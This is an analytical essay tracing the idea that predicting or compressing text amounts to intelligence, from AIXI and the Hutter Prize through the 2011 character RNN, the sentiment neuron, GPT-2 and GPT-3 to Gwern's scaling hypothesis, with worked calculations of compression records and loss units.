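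Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every string. Mahoney gives the standard proof. If such a program existed, another program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print. But the search program would itself be far shorter than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. People can keep finding shorter descriptions of a file, but in general they can't know when they have found the shortest.

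Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its own running time doubles with every bit added to the length limit, so a limit of 300 bits multiplies the running time by about 10^90.

The theory gives fairly weak support to a claim about text, since it applies equally to weather records or video. It concerns an agent that predicts its own observations and the effects of its actions, whereas a program that compresses Wikipedia takes no actions and has no goals. Hutter connects the two with the premise that Wikipedia's first billion bytes contain about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has. He argues that a program should therefore be smarter than a human if it compresses those bytes better. The premise is an empirical claim about Wikipedia and people, and the mathematics gives no reason to believe it.

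One of Hutter's own thought experiments even suggests that the shortest program that prints Wikipedia might contain physics and no explicit model of language. If the universe runs on simple rules from a simple starting point, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate all of it, find the simulated Wikipedia and print the text.

Hutter's better argument for text is a fill-in-the-blanks exercise, in which he removes 12 words from a Wikipedia passage about the characters allowed in HTML and XML documents. Pattern matching is enough to guess that "HTML" and "XML" go before "documents". To fill another gap with "two", the reader has to count the types of reference listed later in the sentence. Other gaps require English grammar or some knowledge of markup languages. Hutter concludes that a program that restores missing words as well as a person should count as understanding the text equally well.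 This is the human-level version of the claim, and it depends on examples like these rather than on AIXI.

### The benchmark and the prize

The benchmark file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of March 3, 2006. About three quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and formatting codes. Mahoney chose the size partly because he estimated that a person reads, hears, says and writes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. He also noted that a gigabyte compressed to one bit per character takes up a billion bits, which is how much memory Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine would need to pass his test.

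A program's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompressor. Counting the decompressor prevents a contestant from storing all of enwik9 in it and submitting an empty file. The rule also penalizes large pretrained models such as Llama 2. Even the much smaller model in *ts_zip*, with 169 million parameters, would take up more space than it saves. *ts_zip* compresses enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of enwik9, to 13.8 million bytes. That is smaller than the result of any program in Mahoney's ranking as of March 2026, but it excludes the size of the model. With model size included, the best result that *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling* obtained on enwik9 without further training was about 18% of the original size, while leading contest entries are below 11%.

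Neural networks can still compete if they start out untrained. The network predicts the next piece of text, the compressor encodes the piece using that prediction, and the network then trains on it. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats each training step as it recovers the text, so the trained parameters don't have to be stored. Hutter recommends this approach to contestants.

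Both contests require exact copies of the text. Mahoney defends this requirement against the objection that people remember ideas and forget the wording. He argues that the wording adds little data, since recording which of 1,000 possible sentences a writer used to express an idea takes only about 10 bits. A contest that accepted paraphrases would also need human judges.

The benchmark and the prize use the same file but have different rules. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* require that anyone be able to download and test a program for free, and they offer no prize. Slow programs can do well. The Hutter Prize rules limit programs to 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on the test machine, and they ban graphics processors. They also count the size of the compressor, and entrants must publish their source code before they are paid. Hutter began in 2006 with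 enwik8 and a nominal fund of €50,000, and in 2020 he moved to enwik9 and raised the fund to €500,000. Beating the record by 1% earns 1% of the fund, and smaller improvements earn nothing.

According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the eighth and most recent win was in September 2024. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll cut the total size to 110,793,128 bytes, an improvement of 1.59%, and received €7,950. The starting record in 2019 was 116,673,681 bytes, so the record has fallen by roughly 1% a year, as Hutter expected. Some of the progress has little to do with language in general. The main changes listed in *fx2-cmix*, the winning program, include a new order for the Wikipedia articles and a step designed for Wikipedia's format.

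Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranked 215 programs as of March 2026. First place went to nncp, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and had a total of 107,261,318 bytes. In September, Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) took second place with a smaller total of 105,388,353 bytes, so a still better program had already appeared. His transformer has 163 million parameters and learns as it reads, but it starts from a small pretrained network of only 4.33 million bytes. It needs two high-end graphics processors and about a week. By late November a dozen programs could beat tufazip, according to Downing (2026) in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. All of them were hybrids that combined neural networks with other methods.

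| Program | Method | Total size (millions of bytes) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Points back to repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 |
| bsc-m03 | Sorts characters by the text around them | 160.4 | 1.28 |
| fx2-cmix | Mixes the predictions of many models | 110.8 | 0.89 |
| nncp | Transformer that learns as it reads | 107.3 | 0.86 |
| tufazip | The same, with a small pretrained start | 105.4 | 0.84 |

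### Have programs reached the human level?

Whether compression programs have reached human level depends on which estimate of human performance one uses. At Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per character, enwik9 would take up 162.5 million bytes, and 31 programs in the March ranking made it smaller than that. One of them, bsc-m03, sorts characters by their surrounding text and took less than three minutes. If 1.3 bits is the right standard, the human-level version of the claim is doubtful, because bsc-m03 plainly doesn't understand Wikipedia.

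The Hutter Prize FAQ instead uses Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, at which a human could compress enwik9 to 75 million bytes. None of these programs has reached that size. Llama 2 needed about 89 million bytes, even without counting the size of the model. If the prize record shrinks by 1% a year, it won't reach 75 million until the 2060s.

Neither number fits enwik9 well. Shannon's subject guessed letters and spaces in a biography, while enwik9 is full of formatting codes, which programs predict easily, and user numbers, which hardly anyone could predict. Mahoney estimated that capitals and punctuation alone add about 0.25 bits per character. He also acknowledged that nobody had measured how well people predict this file. Without that measurement, the records can't confirm or refute the claim that human-level compression requires human-level intelligence.

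### How Mahoney's forecast turned out

In 2009, asked whether the benchmark would lead to AI, Mahoney answered that this was unknown. He believed that a program would solve the problem of building a language model if it compressed the file as well as people can predict it. He thought that giving such a model the knowledge it needed for a particular use was a separate problem.

By November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, he was much more confident. He recalled starting the benchmark with the claim that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test, and wrote that the results were now proving useful. He noted that the top compressors used neural networks just like those in the new language models. He had earlier treated learning from unlabeled text as an open question, but now wrote that natural language was completely learnable that way.

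Mahoney was right about much of this. He bet on programs that learn from text rather than on hand-written rules, and he wanted limits on computing power to loosen as hardware improved. Chatbots built on next-token prediction have made the practical version of the claim far more believable than it was in 2006. They are an imperfect test of his argument, though, because developers train them further after pretraining.

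Mahoney was wrong about how much text to use. He argued that a file larger than a gigabyte would lead to worse language models, because a program could count how often a sentence had occurred instead of learning grammar and meaning. The models that seemed to vindicate him in 2023 were trained on thousands of times as much text.

The contests also probably did not help produce those models. The transformer used in the compressors came from mainstream AI research, where it was developed for translation. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay sympathetic to the idea behind the contest, finds that the contest had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from researchers' use of enwik8 and enwik9 as test files.

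The essay blames the rule that adds a model's size to the size of its compressed output. If a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it has to compress about 800 terabytes before the savings make up for its extra size, and enwik9 is only a thousandth of a terabyte. The essay proposes testing models on changes made to Wikipedia after the models are submitted. Contestants couldn't memorize text that didn't exist yet, so the contest wouldn't need to count the model's size. It would give up the search for the shortest program, which is central to Hutter's argument, but it would still measure the ability that Mahoney's argument depends on.

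## From character prediction to GPT-2, 2011–2019

By 2011 the argument had spread from file compression to neural network research. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained a network to predict text one character at a time. They wrote that this task could have practical uses in improving file compression and making computers easier to use for people with physical disabilities. They also cited Hutter, "more speculatively", for the view that reaching the limit of text compression requires an understanding "equivalent to intelligence".

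They added a short argument. A compressor can improve a lot by learning vocabulary, syntax and shallow associations, such as the fact that "milk" often appears soon after "cow". Past a certain point, they wrote, any improvement "must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". Hutter's remark was about the ideal limit, while this argument also covers programs well short of it. The argument is only useful if one knows roughly where shallow associations stop helping, and they didn't estimate that.

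### Brackets and the best compressor

The network was recurrent, meaning that it kept a list of numbers summarizing the text so far and updated it after each character. Such a summary can in theory carry information over long distances, but these networks were so hard to train that most researchers had given up on them until Martens developed a better training method in 2010. (Sutskever recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that this method first convinced him that deep networks were powerful.) Sutskever and his coauthors also let each new character control how the summary changed. For instance, an "i" after "fix" or "break" makes "ing" likely, but neither the verb nor the "i" alone is nearly as good a clue.

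Their network had 1,500 units and 4.9 million parameters, and training took about five days on eight graphics processors for each of three collections of text. Each collection had about 100 million characters, with the last 10 million set aside for testing. One competitor was the sequence memoizer, a statistical method that predicts from earlier occurrences of the same or similar strings. The other was a version of PAQ, Mahoney's compression program, which mixes the predictions of many simple models. The researchers turned off PAQ's built-in English dictionary because the network had nothing like it. The results, in bits per character, were:

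| Text | Sequence memoizer | PAQ | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| *New York Times* | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| Machine learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 |

The network beat the memoizer and lost to PAQ on all three. But when the researchers gave it "(ABC et al", a citation to a made-up author, it continued with a year and a closing bracket, as in "(ABC et al., 2003)". Without the opening bracket, it put the year in its own brackets. Neither PAQ nor the memoizer was sensitive to the opening bracket, because both look for exact matches with earlier text and neither had seen this string before.

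PAQ had the lowest loss but missed a simple piece of structure that the network had learned, which was how to handle brackets. This fits poorly with the idea that a lower loss means a deeper understanding of the text. Brackets are rare enough that handling them correctly hardly affects the average loss.

The network was still far from understanding anything. Given the prompt "The meaning of life is", it produced "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", the most intriguing of up to ten attempts. In another test, the researchers shuffled seven consecutive words from *Anna Karenina* and had the network pick the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders. It found the right one 34% of the time, against 27% for the memoizer. The paper ends by suggesting that "brute force alone" might do much better, given networks with millions of units and billions of connections.

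### A fifth of a bit

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) considered the same idea in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* and decided against it. They wanted a network to learn about words from unlabeled text, so that it could label parts of speech, names and grammatical roles with little help from linguists. Predicting the next word was an obvious way to do this. But Cover and King's bettors had reached 1.25 bits per character, and Teahan and Cleary's letter-counting program had reached 1.46. People draw on everything they know about language and the world, yet they were only about 0.2 bits ahead. The paper questioned whether a machine could learn "the grammatical structure of the English language and the nature of the world" from that difference.

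The comparison understates the gap because the two figures come from different passages. On the passage the bettors used, Teahan and Cleary's program trailed them by almost 0.5 bits. But a larger gap doesn't resolve Collobert and colleagues' main concern, that common phrases largely determine the loss even though a rare but correct phrase matters just as much for learning syntax. They also feared that measuring such small differences reliably would take impractically large amounts of text.

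They therefore trained their network on a different task. It read a window of 11 words and gave it a score, f. The researchers then replaced the middle word with another word from the dictionary, had the network score the altered window, and applied the penalty

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - f(\text{real}) + f(\text{altered})\}$$

For example, the real text might be "the train left the station at noon" and the altered text "the train left the banana at noon". If the network scores them 3.0 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. There is no penalty once the real text leads by at least 1. The network never has to estimate probabilities, and high precision about common phrases brings no benefit.

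After four weeks of training on Wikipedia, the network represented words with similar meanings in similar ways. The nearest neighbors of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany, and those of "Xbox" included the Amiga and the PlayStation. When the researchers had trained a network only on labeled examples, the nearest neighbors of "France" had included "persuade" and "Blackstock". So the network learned something about the world from unlabeled text, but the researchers had chosen its training task specifically to avoid the loss that the AI-completeness claim is about.

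### The sentiment neuron

Six years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI found a more direct sign that ordinary prediction can teach a network about meaning. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text. The network had 4,096 units and about 82 million parameters. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte.

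They then checked whether the network had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They trained a simple classifier to label each review using the values of the network's 4,096 units after it had read the review. On sentences from movie reviews, this reached 91.8% accuracy, beating the previous record of 90.2%, held by a combination of 30 models. A few dozen to a few hundred labeled examples were enough to match or beat systems trained on thousands.

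When few labels were available, the classifier worked best with a penalty that pushed it to ignore most of the units, which suggested that a few units held nearly all of the useful information. The researchers looked at which units the classifier relied on and found one that tracked sentiment by itself. Its values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cutoff on this unit classified 92.30% of a set of movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together and 94.09% for the best system at the time.

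Fixing the unit's value also changed the text the network generated. With the value at 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" With the value at −1, it produced complaints about wasted money and broken products, although some sentences were still cheerful.

The network was trained without sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the concept showed up so cleanly in one unit, but their best guess was that sentiment helps with prediction. For example, suppose a review reads "The strap broke after two days. I am very ___" and the next word is "disappointed". If a network that ignores sentiment gives that word a probability of 1/8, and one that tracks sentiment gives it 1/2, tracking sentiment lowers the prediction loss by 2 bits (the numbers are invented). Sentiment helps predict words throughout a review, so training strongly favors a network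 that tracks it.

This is good evidence for one step in the argument, that a network can learn a concept because the concept makes text easier to predict. But the researchers had picked the training text to suit the test. Sentiment matters in almost every product review, so it affects the average loss far more than a rare grammatical construction or a fact about chemistry would. The result doesn't address the concern about rare cases that had deterred Collobert and colleagues.

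The network did worse on text other than product reviews. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it reached 95.22% accuracy with hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, slightly below a simple classifier that counted short phrases. It did poorly at judging whether two sentences had related meanings, in a test based on captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained only on product reviews to do better, and suggested training on a wider mix of text.

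### One minimum for every task

OpenAI's GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the 2011 network. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They chose pages linked from Reddit posts with a net score of at least three, as a sign that somebody had found the pages worth reading.

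They also gave an argument for why this might teach a model to do more than continue web pages. People normally train a translation system on pairs of sentences, and penalize it only for errors in the translation. But one can write the task, the input and the output as a single piece of text: "translate to French", then the English, then the French. A language model that reads this text has to predict all of it, including the French. The translation system's loss is therefore one part of the language model's loss:

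$$L_{\text{whole text}} = L_{\text{translation}} + L_{\text{everything else}}$$

A model with the true probabilities has the lowest possible loss at every position, so it minimizes both parts. No other model can reach the same total by doing better on one part and worse on the other, since neither part can go any lower. In the paper's terms, the global minimum of the unsupervised objective (predict everything) is also the global minimum of the supervised one (predict the answers). The same reasoning applies to summarizing, answering questions and any other task people do in writing. Mahoney had already noted that a perfect model of text would answer questions as people do, and the new argument connects this to the loss that training reduces.

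The web contains translations that nobody wrote as training examples. In one page from GPT-2's training text, a man named Burr says that he hates the word "perfume" and that it's "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Predicting the last word is a small translation problem. Here are some invented average losses, in bits, for passages like this one:

| Model | Surrounding words | "parfum" | Total |
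|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 40 | 0.2 | 40.2 |
| Model A | 45 | 0.2 | 45.2 |
| Model B | 40 | 4 | 44 |

A model with the minimum total of 40.2 bits must be as good as possible at the translation, because it can't have made up for a worse translation by saving bits elsewhere. Above the minimum, a lower total doesn't guarantee better translation. Model B has a lower total than model A, but it gives "parfum" a probability of only 1/16, while A gives it about 87%. The argument describes the result of perfect training, but it doesn't show that a model gets better at translation during training or that training gets close to that result.

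Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy" and wrote that the problem becomes whether one can optimize the objective to convergence in practice. In their early experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with ordinary supervised training. They described the move from tidy examples to messy real web pages as a large step. Their "speculation" was that a big enough model would start to learn the tasks people performed in its training text.

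There were good reasons to doubt that training would bring a model's loss close to the minimum. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) estimated that the best models of a standard collection of news sentences were at least 0.89 bits per word above the lowest possible loss. GPT-2 was still improving when training stopped. Translation also had very little influence on its loss, because the researchers had filtered out pages in other languages. A later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text. If GPT-2's loss on that French had been one bit per byte higher, its average loss would have risen by only 0.00025 bits per byte.

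Even at the minimum, a model would mistranslate as often as people do, just as Mahoney's ideal machine would get long multiplications wrong.

### Strong and weak results

The researchers tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", which here means without further training for the task. They used the input text to indicate the task instead. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article, because people on the internet write this before a short version. For translation and factual questions, they put solved examples before the new one.

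| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage that needs long context | 63.2% | 59.2%, previous best |
| What an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | About 64%, previous best |
| Questions about a document | 55 | 89, people |
| News summaries | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences |
| French to English | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without translated pairs |
| English to French | 5 | Slightly higher, word-by-word substitution |
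| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30% to 50%, systems that search documents |

The scores without percent signs measure how many words or phrases the output shares with human answers. GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight standard language modeling tests, without training on any of them.

GPT-2 did best on the tests that most resembled ordinary prediction. It translated French into English much better than English into French, which makes sense because its training data contained a huge amount of English and hardly any French. Its French-to-English score of 11.5 still surprised the researchers, who had tried to keep French out of the data, and it beat several earlier systems built for unsupervised translation. GPT-2's summaries read like summaries but got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Removing "TL;DR:" from the prompt lowered the summary score by 6.4 points, so the phrase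 did prompt GPT-2 to do something like summarization.

Some of the better scores were less impressive than they looked. On questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples, but the researchers noticed that it often answered "who" questions by giving any name in the document. The pronoun test had only 273 items. On factual questions, GPT-2 wrongly answered that California is the largest US state by area, and assigned that answer a probability of 59%.

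The best evidence for the practical version of the claim was that performance generally improved with model size. Radford and colleagues trained four models, the smallest with 117 million parameters. GPT-2, the largest, answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, but the researchers still judged its zero-shot performance far from usable in practice.

### Was it a step toward general intelligence?

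In a March 2019 lecture, Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding". Seabrook (2019) asked him about this for *The Next Word*, an article in *The New Yorker*. Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally. He meant that a system that predicts the next word "well enough" ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. He developed this view in later interviews.

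The lecture gave the ideal version, much as the 2011 paper had. The phrase "well enough" makes it a claim about machines that people might build, which is more interesting but harder to test. Unless someone specifies how well, any failure can be blamed on imperfect prediction.

The blogger Scott Alexander went further in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, writing that modeling language "necessarily involves modeling the world". He compared GPT-2 with the brain, which he described as a prediction machine. He used the example of a battle scene that GPT-2 wrote from a prompt about Legolas and Gimli. The scene included Aragorn, Gandalf and a victory speech, as *The Lord of the Rings* might, but it was inconsistent about whether there were one or two Rings, and it described Gimli as both in the thick of the battle and not part of it. Alexander thought it read like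 a dream, and suggested that weak prediction machines may just sound this way.

A machine learning researcher replied that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet. Alexander answered that people do this too (audio version in SSC Podcast, 2019). In his analogy, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria, a better one changes some words, and the best one keeps only the idea and rewords it entirely, which nobody calls plagiarism. On this view, GPT-2 differs from a person in how finely it blends. The analogy shows that copying and understanding can lie on a continuum, but it gives no reason to think that more training on prediction will move a model all the way along it.

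*Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* argues that GPT-2 could define terms, use words properly and summarize, and that this is understanding for most practical purposes. *Implications of GPT-2*, a forum post, argues that if a successor could write one side of a convincing Turing test, people could have it simulate AI safety researchers working on the problem. The appeal was that this might lead to superintelligence without starting from a machine that pursued a goal of its own. In reply, one commenter doubted that GPT-2 was any step toward passing a strict Turing test.

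The doubters mostly pointed to GPT-2's mistakes. *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* observes that the model's samples look normal when skimmed but stop making sense when read carefully. In the sample OpenAI showcased, a news story about unicorns, the animals are named for their one distinctive horn but have four horns in the next sentence. The essay concludes that GPT-2 could pass a Turing test "against humans on autopilot", and that a convincing style doesn't require reasoning. A model trained to minimize average loss would be expected to make such mistakes, since most words in a news story depend on style and topic, and very few depend on details such as the number of horns.

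The psychologist Steven Pinker told Seabrook that GPT-2's output was "superficially plausible gobbledygook". He argued that real language starts from a meaning the speaker wants to express, while GPT-2 only produces a string of words that sounds like English. Seabrook had GPT-2 continue Pinker's comments, and almost everyone he asked failed to spot where Pinker stopped. Pinker is right about how people speak, but a system that predicts what people write may still have to infer what they mean, and the sentiment neuron was a small example of this. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond called GPT-2 "a very sophisticated card trick". David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, bet that machines would come to understand language only by combining learning with built-in knowledge.

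The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the most direct reply to Sutskever in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). "Prediction does not equal understanding", he wrote, because people constantly understand sentences they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they could understand the comparison. Marcus took understanding to mean working out what has happened and keeping track of it, which GPT-2 couldn't do. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, it gave a total of five. Given four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It gave Greek as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Athens, but English for someone from Hamburg.

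The point about Shakespeare doesn't weaken Sutskever's claim much, because even a perfect predictor often gives a low probability to the word that comes next. GPT-2's wrong answers about trophies and cookies are failures of prediction as well as of understanding, since a perfect predictor would give "three" and "four" high probabilities. They show that GPT-2 was far from perfect, which Sutskever hadn't denied. They turned out to be a poor guide to what this kind of system could ever learn. Later language models answer such questions easily, though developers also train those models further after pretraining.

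The same mistakes are a much bigger problem for the human-level version of the claim. The 0.2-bit gap that Collobert and colleagues had asked about had closed by 2019. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that neural language models had reached 0.99 bits per character on enwik8. GPT-2 reached 0.98 on text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to the 27 characters that Shannon used, compared with a combined 1.25 for Cover and King's bettors on the biography they were given. Nobody had measured people on text8, and GPT-2 could look back over far more text than most of Shannon's or Cover's successors gave their subjects. But unless people would do much better on text8 than they did in those experiments, GPT-2 had matched their average loss while it still could not add one trophy to two.

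## Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis" and GPT-3, 2020

GPT-2 left open whether a much larger model, trained the same way, would stop making such mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI published evidence on this question from measurements of how loss falls as models grow and from GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. The pseudonymous writer Gwern combined this evidence in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, one of the best-known arguments that predicting text could lead to general intelligence. The essay contains the ideal, human-level and practical versions of the claim and moves between them quickly.

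### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting it. Under a power law, multiplying a resource by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

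Gwern uses the version that OpenAI fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here C is the computing used in training, in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.73. Gwern then asks about a hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times as much computing. Since 1,000 to the power −0.048 is 0.72, its loss would be 0.72 × 1.73, or about 1.24. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times as much computing.

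The formula can't hold forever, because with enough computing it predicts a loss below any entropy that text might have. Kaplan and colleagues noticed a related problem. Their recipe for efficient training called for much larger models but only slightly more data, and at some point the loss predicted from computing fell below the loss predicted from data. The two predictions crossed at about 10,000 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats per token, and GPT-3 was already close to that point. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this loss might be roughly the entropy of the text, but warned that the location of the crossing was highly uncertain.

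Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found similar laws for images, video and mathematics. They could estimate a floor on the loss for most of these, but not for language, even with GPT-3's results. Nobody had a good theory of why the laws held, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls this unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the experiments behind it, which would make an extrapolation over a factor of 1,000 speculative.

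### What GPT-3 could do

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. Loss stayed close to Kaplan and colleagues' power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute than they had covered.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. In the "few-shot" setting, the prompt contained some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. GPT-3 then continued the text, with no change to its parameters.

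| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage that needs long context | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Questions about a document | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of a set of trivia questions in the few-shot setting, compared with 68.0% for a system that was trained for the task and could look up documents. It could add three-digit numbers and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing a definition. People had trouble telling its short news articles from real ones.

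GPT-3 also had odd weaknesses. When asked whether one sentence implied another, or whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did little better than chance. It had difficulty with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Its longer texts still lost coherence and contradicted themselves.

Brown and colleagues addressed the worry that a lower loss might come only from quirks of the training text, and reported that it brought consistent gains across a wide range of tasks. But they noted that their objective "weights every token equally", with no notion of which tokens matter. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other kinds of data such as images.

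### The pretraining thesis, stage by stage

Gwern's argument begins with the observation that people's writing depends on logic, causes, history and the behavior of physical objects. A model that predicts the writing as well as possible has to capture all of that. It picks up the easy patterns first, so as training goes on, the errors that remain are increasingly the hard ones. The essay attaches a rough loss to each stage:

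| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common letters and spaces are | About 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | Under 3 |
| Some word order and grammar | About 2 |
| Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | 1 to 2 |
| What a person would know and work out | About 0.7 |

The early stages go quickly because every character of the training text helps. Words take longer to learn, since there are thousands of them and each is fairly rare. At the next stage, the model predicts "Washington" with somewhat higher probability after "Jefferson", but it still ignores grammar. Later it learns how "after" works in "Jefferson was President after", and its sentences begin to mean something, though it may put the two presidents in the wrong order.

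In Gwern's next example, every reader notices when "he" replaces "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Yet a model that understands the pronoun perfectly gains very little over one that guesses between "he" and "she" at random. The random guesser gives the right pronoun a probability of 1/2, which adds 1 bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Gwern's figure of under 0.02. The average gain would be smaller still in ordinary text, where few sentences depend on such a pronoun.

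The errors that remain are ones like calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive. Gwern estimates that these add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. By this point a model may be convincing for a few sentences, and almost everything that separates it from a person shows up only as tiny differences in loss.

Gwern explains in a footnote that the numbers are only illustrative and come from watching small networks that predict one character at a time. They overstate how well a model's loss shows which stage it has reached. IBM's trigram model (1.75 bits) and Teahan and Cleary's letter-counting program (1.46, on simplified text) both scored in the range where Gwern's imagined model handles pronouns and genres, but they could do neither.

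### "The last bits are deepest"

Gwern concludes that the final reductions in loss are the most valuable, because they require most of what people mean by intelligence. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and style, it can improve further only by better predicting text that depends on the steps of an argument, who knows what at a dinner party, or the fact that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen. The essay quotes Collobert and colleagues' question about the 0.2-bit gap. They took the gap as a reason to train on something else, but Gwern takes it as a sign that a small difference in loss can reflect a large difference in intelligence.

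Gwern draws an analogy with human decisions. Most of what people do is routine, like picking up a mug or walking down stairs, and nearly everyone can do it. People differ in rare choices, and a single bad one out of millions can send someone to prison. Averaged over all actions, the difference between a wise person and a foolish one would look negligible.

This explains why a small reduction in loss *could* matter a great deal, but a model can also achieve such a reduction by memorizing surnames, product codes and the results of old football matches. The argument that lower loss leads to intelligence therefore needs a reason why a model would learn the general skill instead of more trivia.

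Gwern argues that memorizing eventually becomes harder than learning a general method. Early in training, storing examples of sums is easier than learning to add. A network might store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method would take up. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and far more with longer ones. With enough varied examples, the simplest way to predict sums is to do addition. Gwern thinks the same pressure, applied across many tasks, led GPT-3 to learn how to pick up new tasks from examples. This account is plausible for arithmetic, which has a short general rule and endless examples, but much of human knowledge doesn't have both.

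Henighan and colleagues found some evidence in image models for the idea that the "last few bits" might hold important information about meaning. They trained models to predict pixels, then trained them further to say what an image showed. Larger models kept getting better at recognizing images even when their prediction loss was hardly falling. The paper's mathematics results gave the idea less support. On problems harder than those in training, a model's performance depended almost entirely on its loss on problems like those in training, and being larger didn't help beyond lowering that loss.

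### Checking the units

Gwern compares a human level of about 0.7 bits per character with losses for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to consider how far the models still have to go, but these numbers are in three different units.

GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and Henighan and colleagues list the GPT-3 law as a loss in nats per token, in a slightly different form that gives the same values. Dividing 1.73 by 0.693 gives 2.50 bits per token. Tokens averaged 4.3 characters in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, so this is about 0.58 bits per character. At four characters per token, it would be 0.63.

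The same conversion can be applied to the other points on Gwern's curve:

| Point on the curve | Petaflop-days | Nats per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's human level, 0.7 bits per character | 77 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Hypothetical GPT-4 | 3.6 million | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| Human level guessed in a footnote | 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.29 |

On these figures, GPT-3 had already passed the human level of 0.7. By Gwern's own formula, a model could have reached that level with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute.

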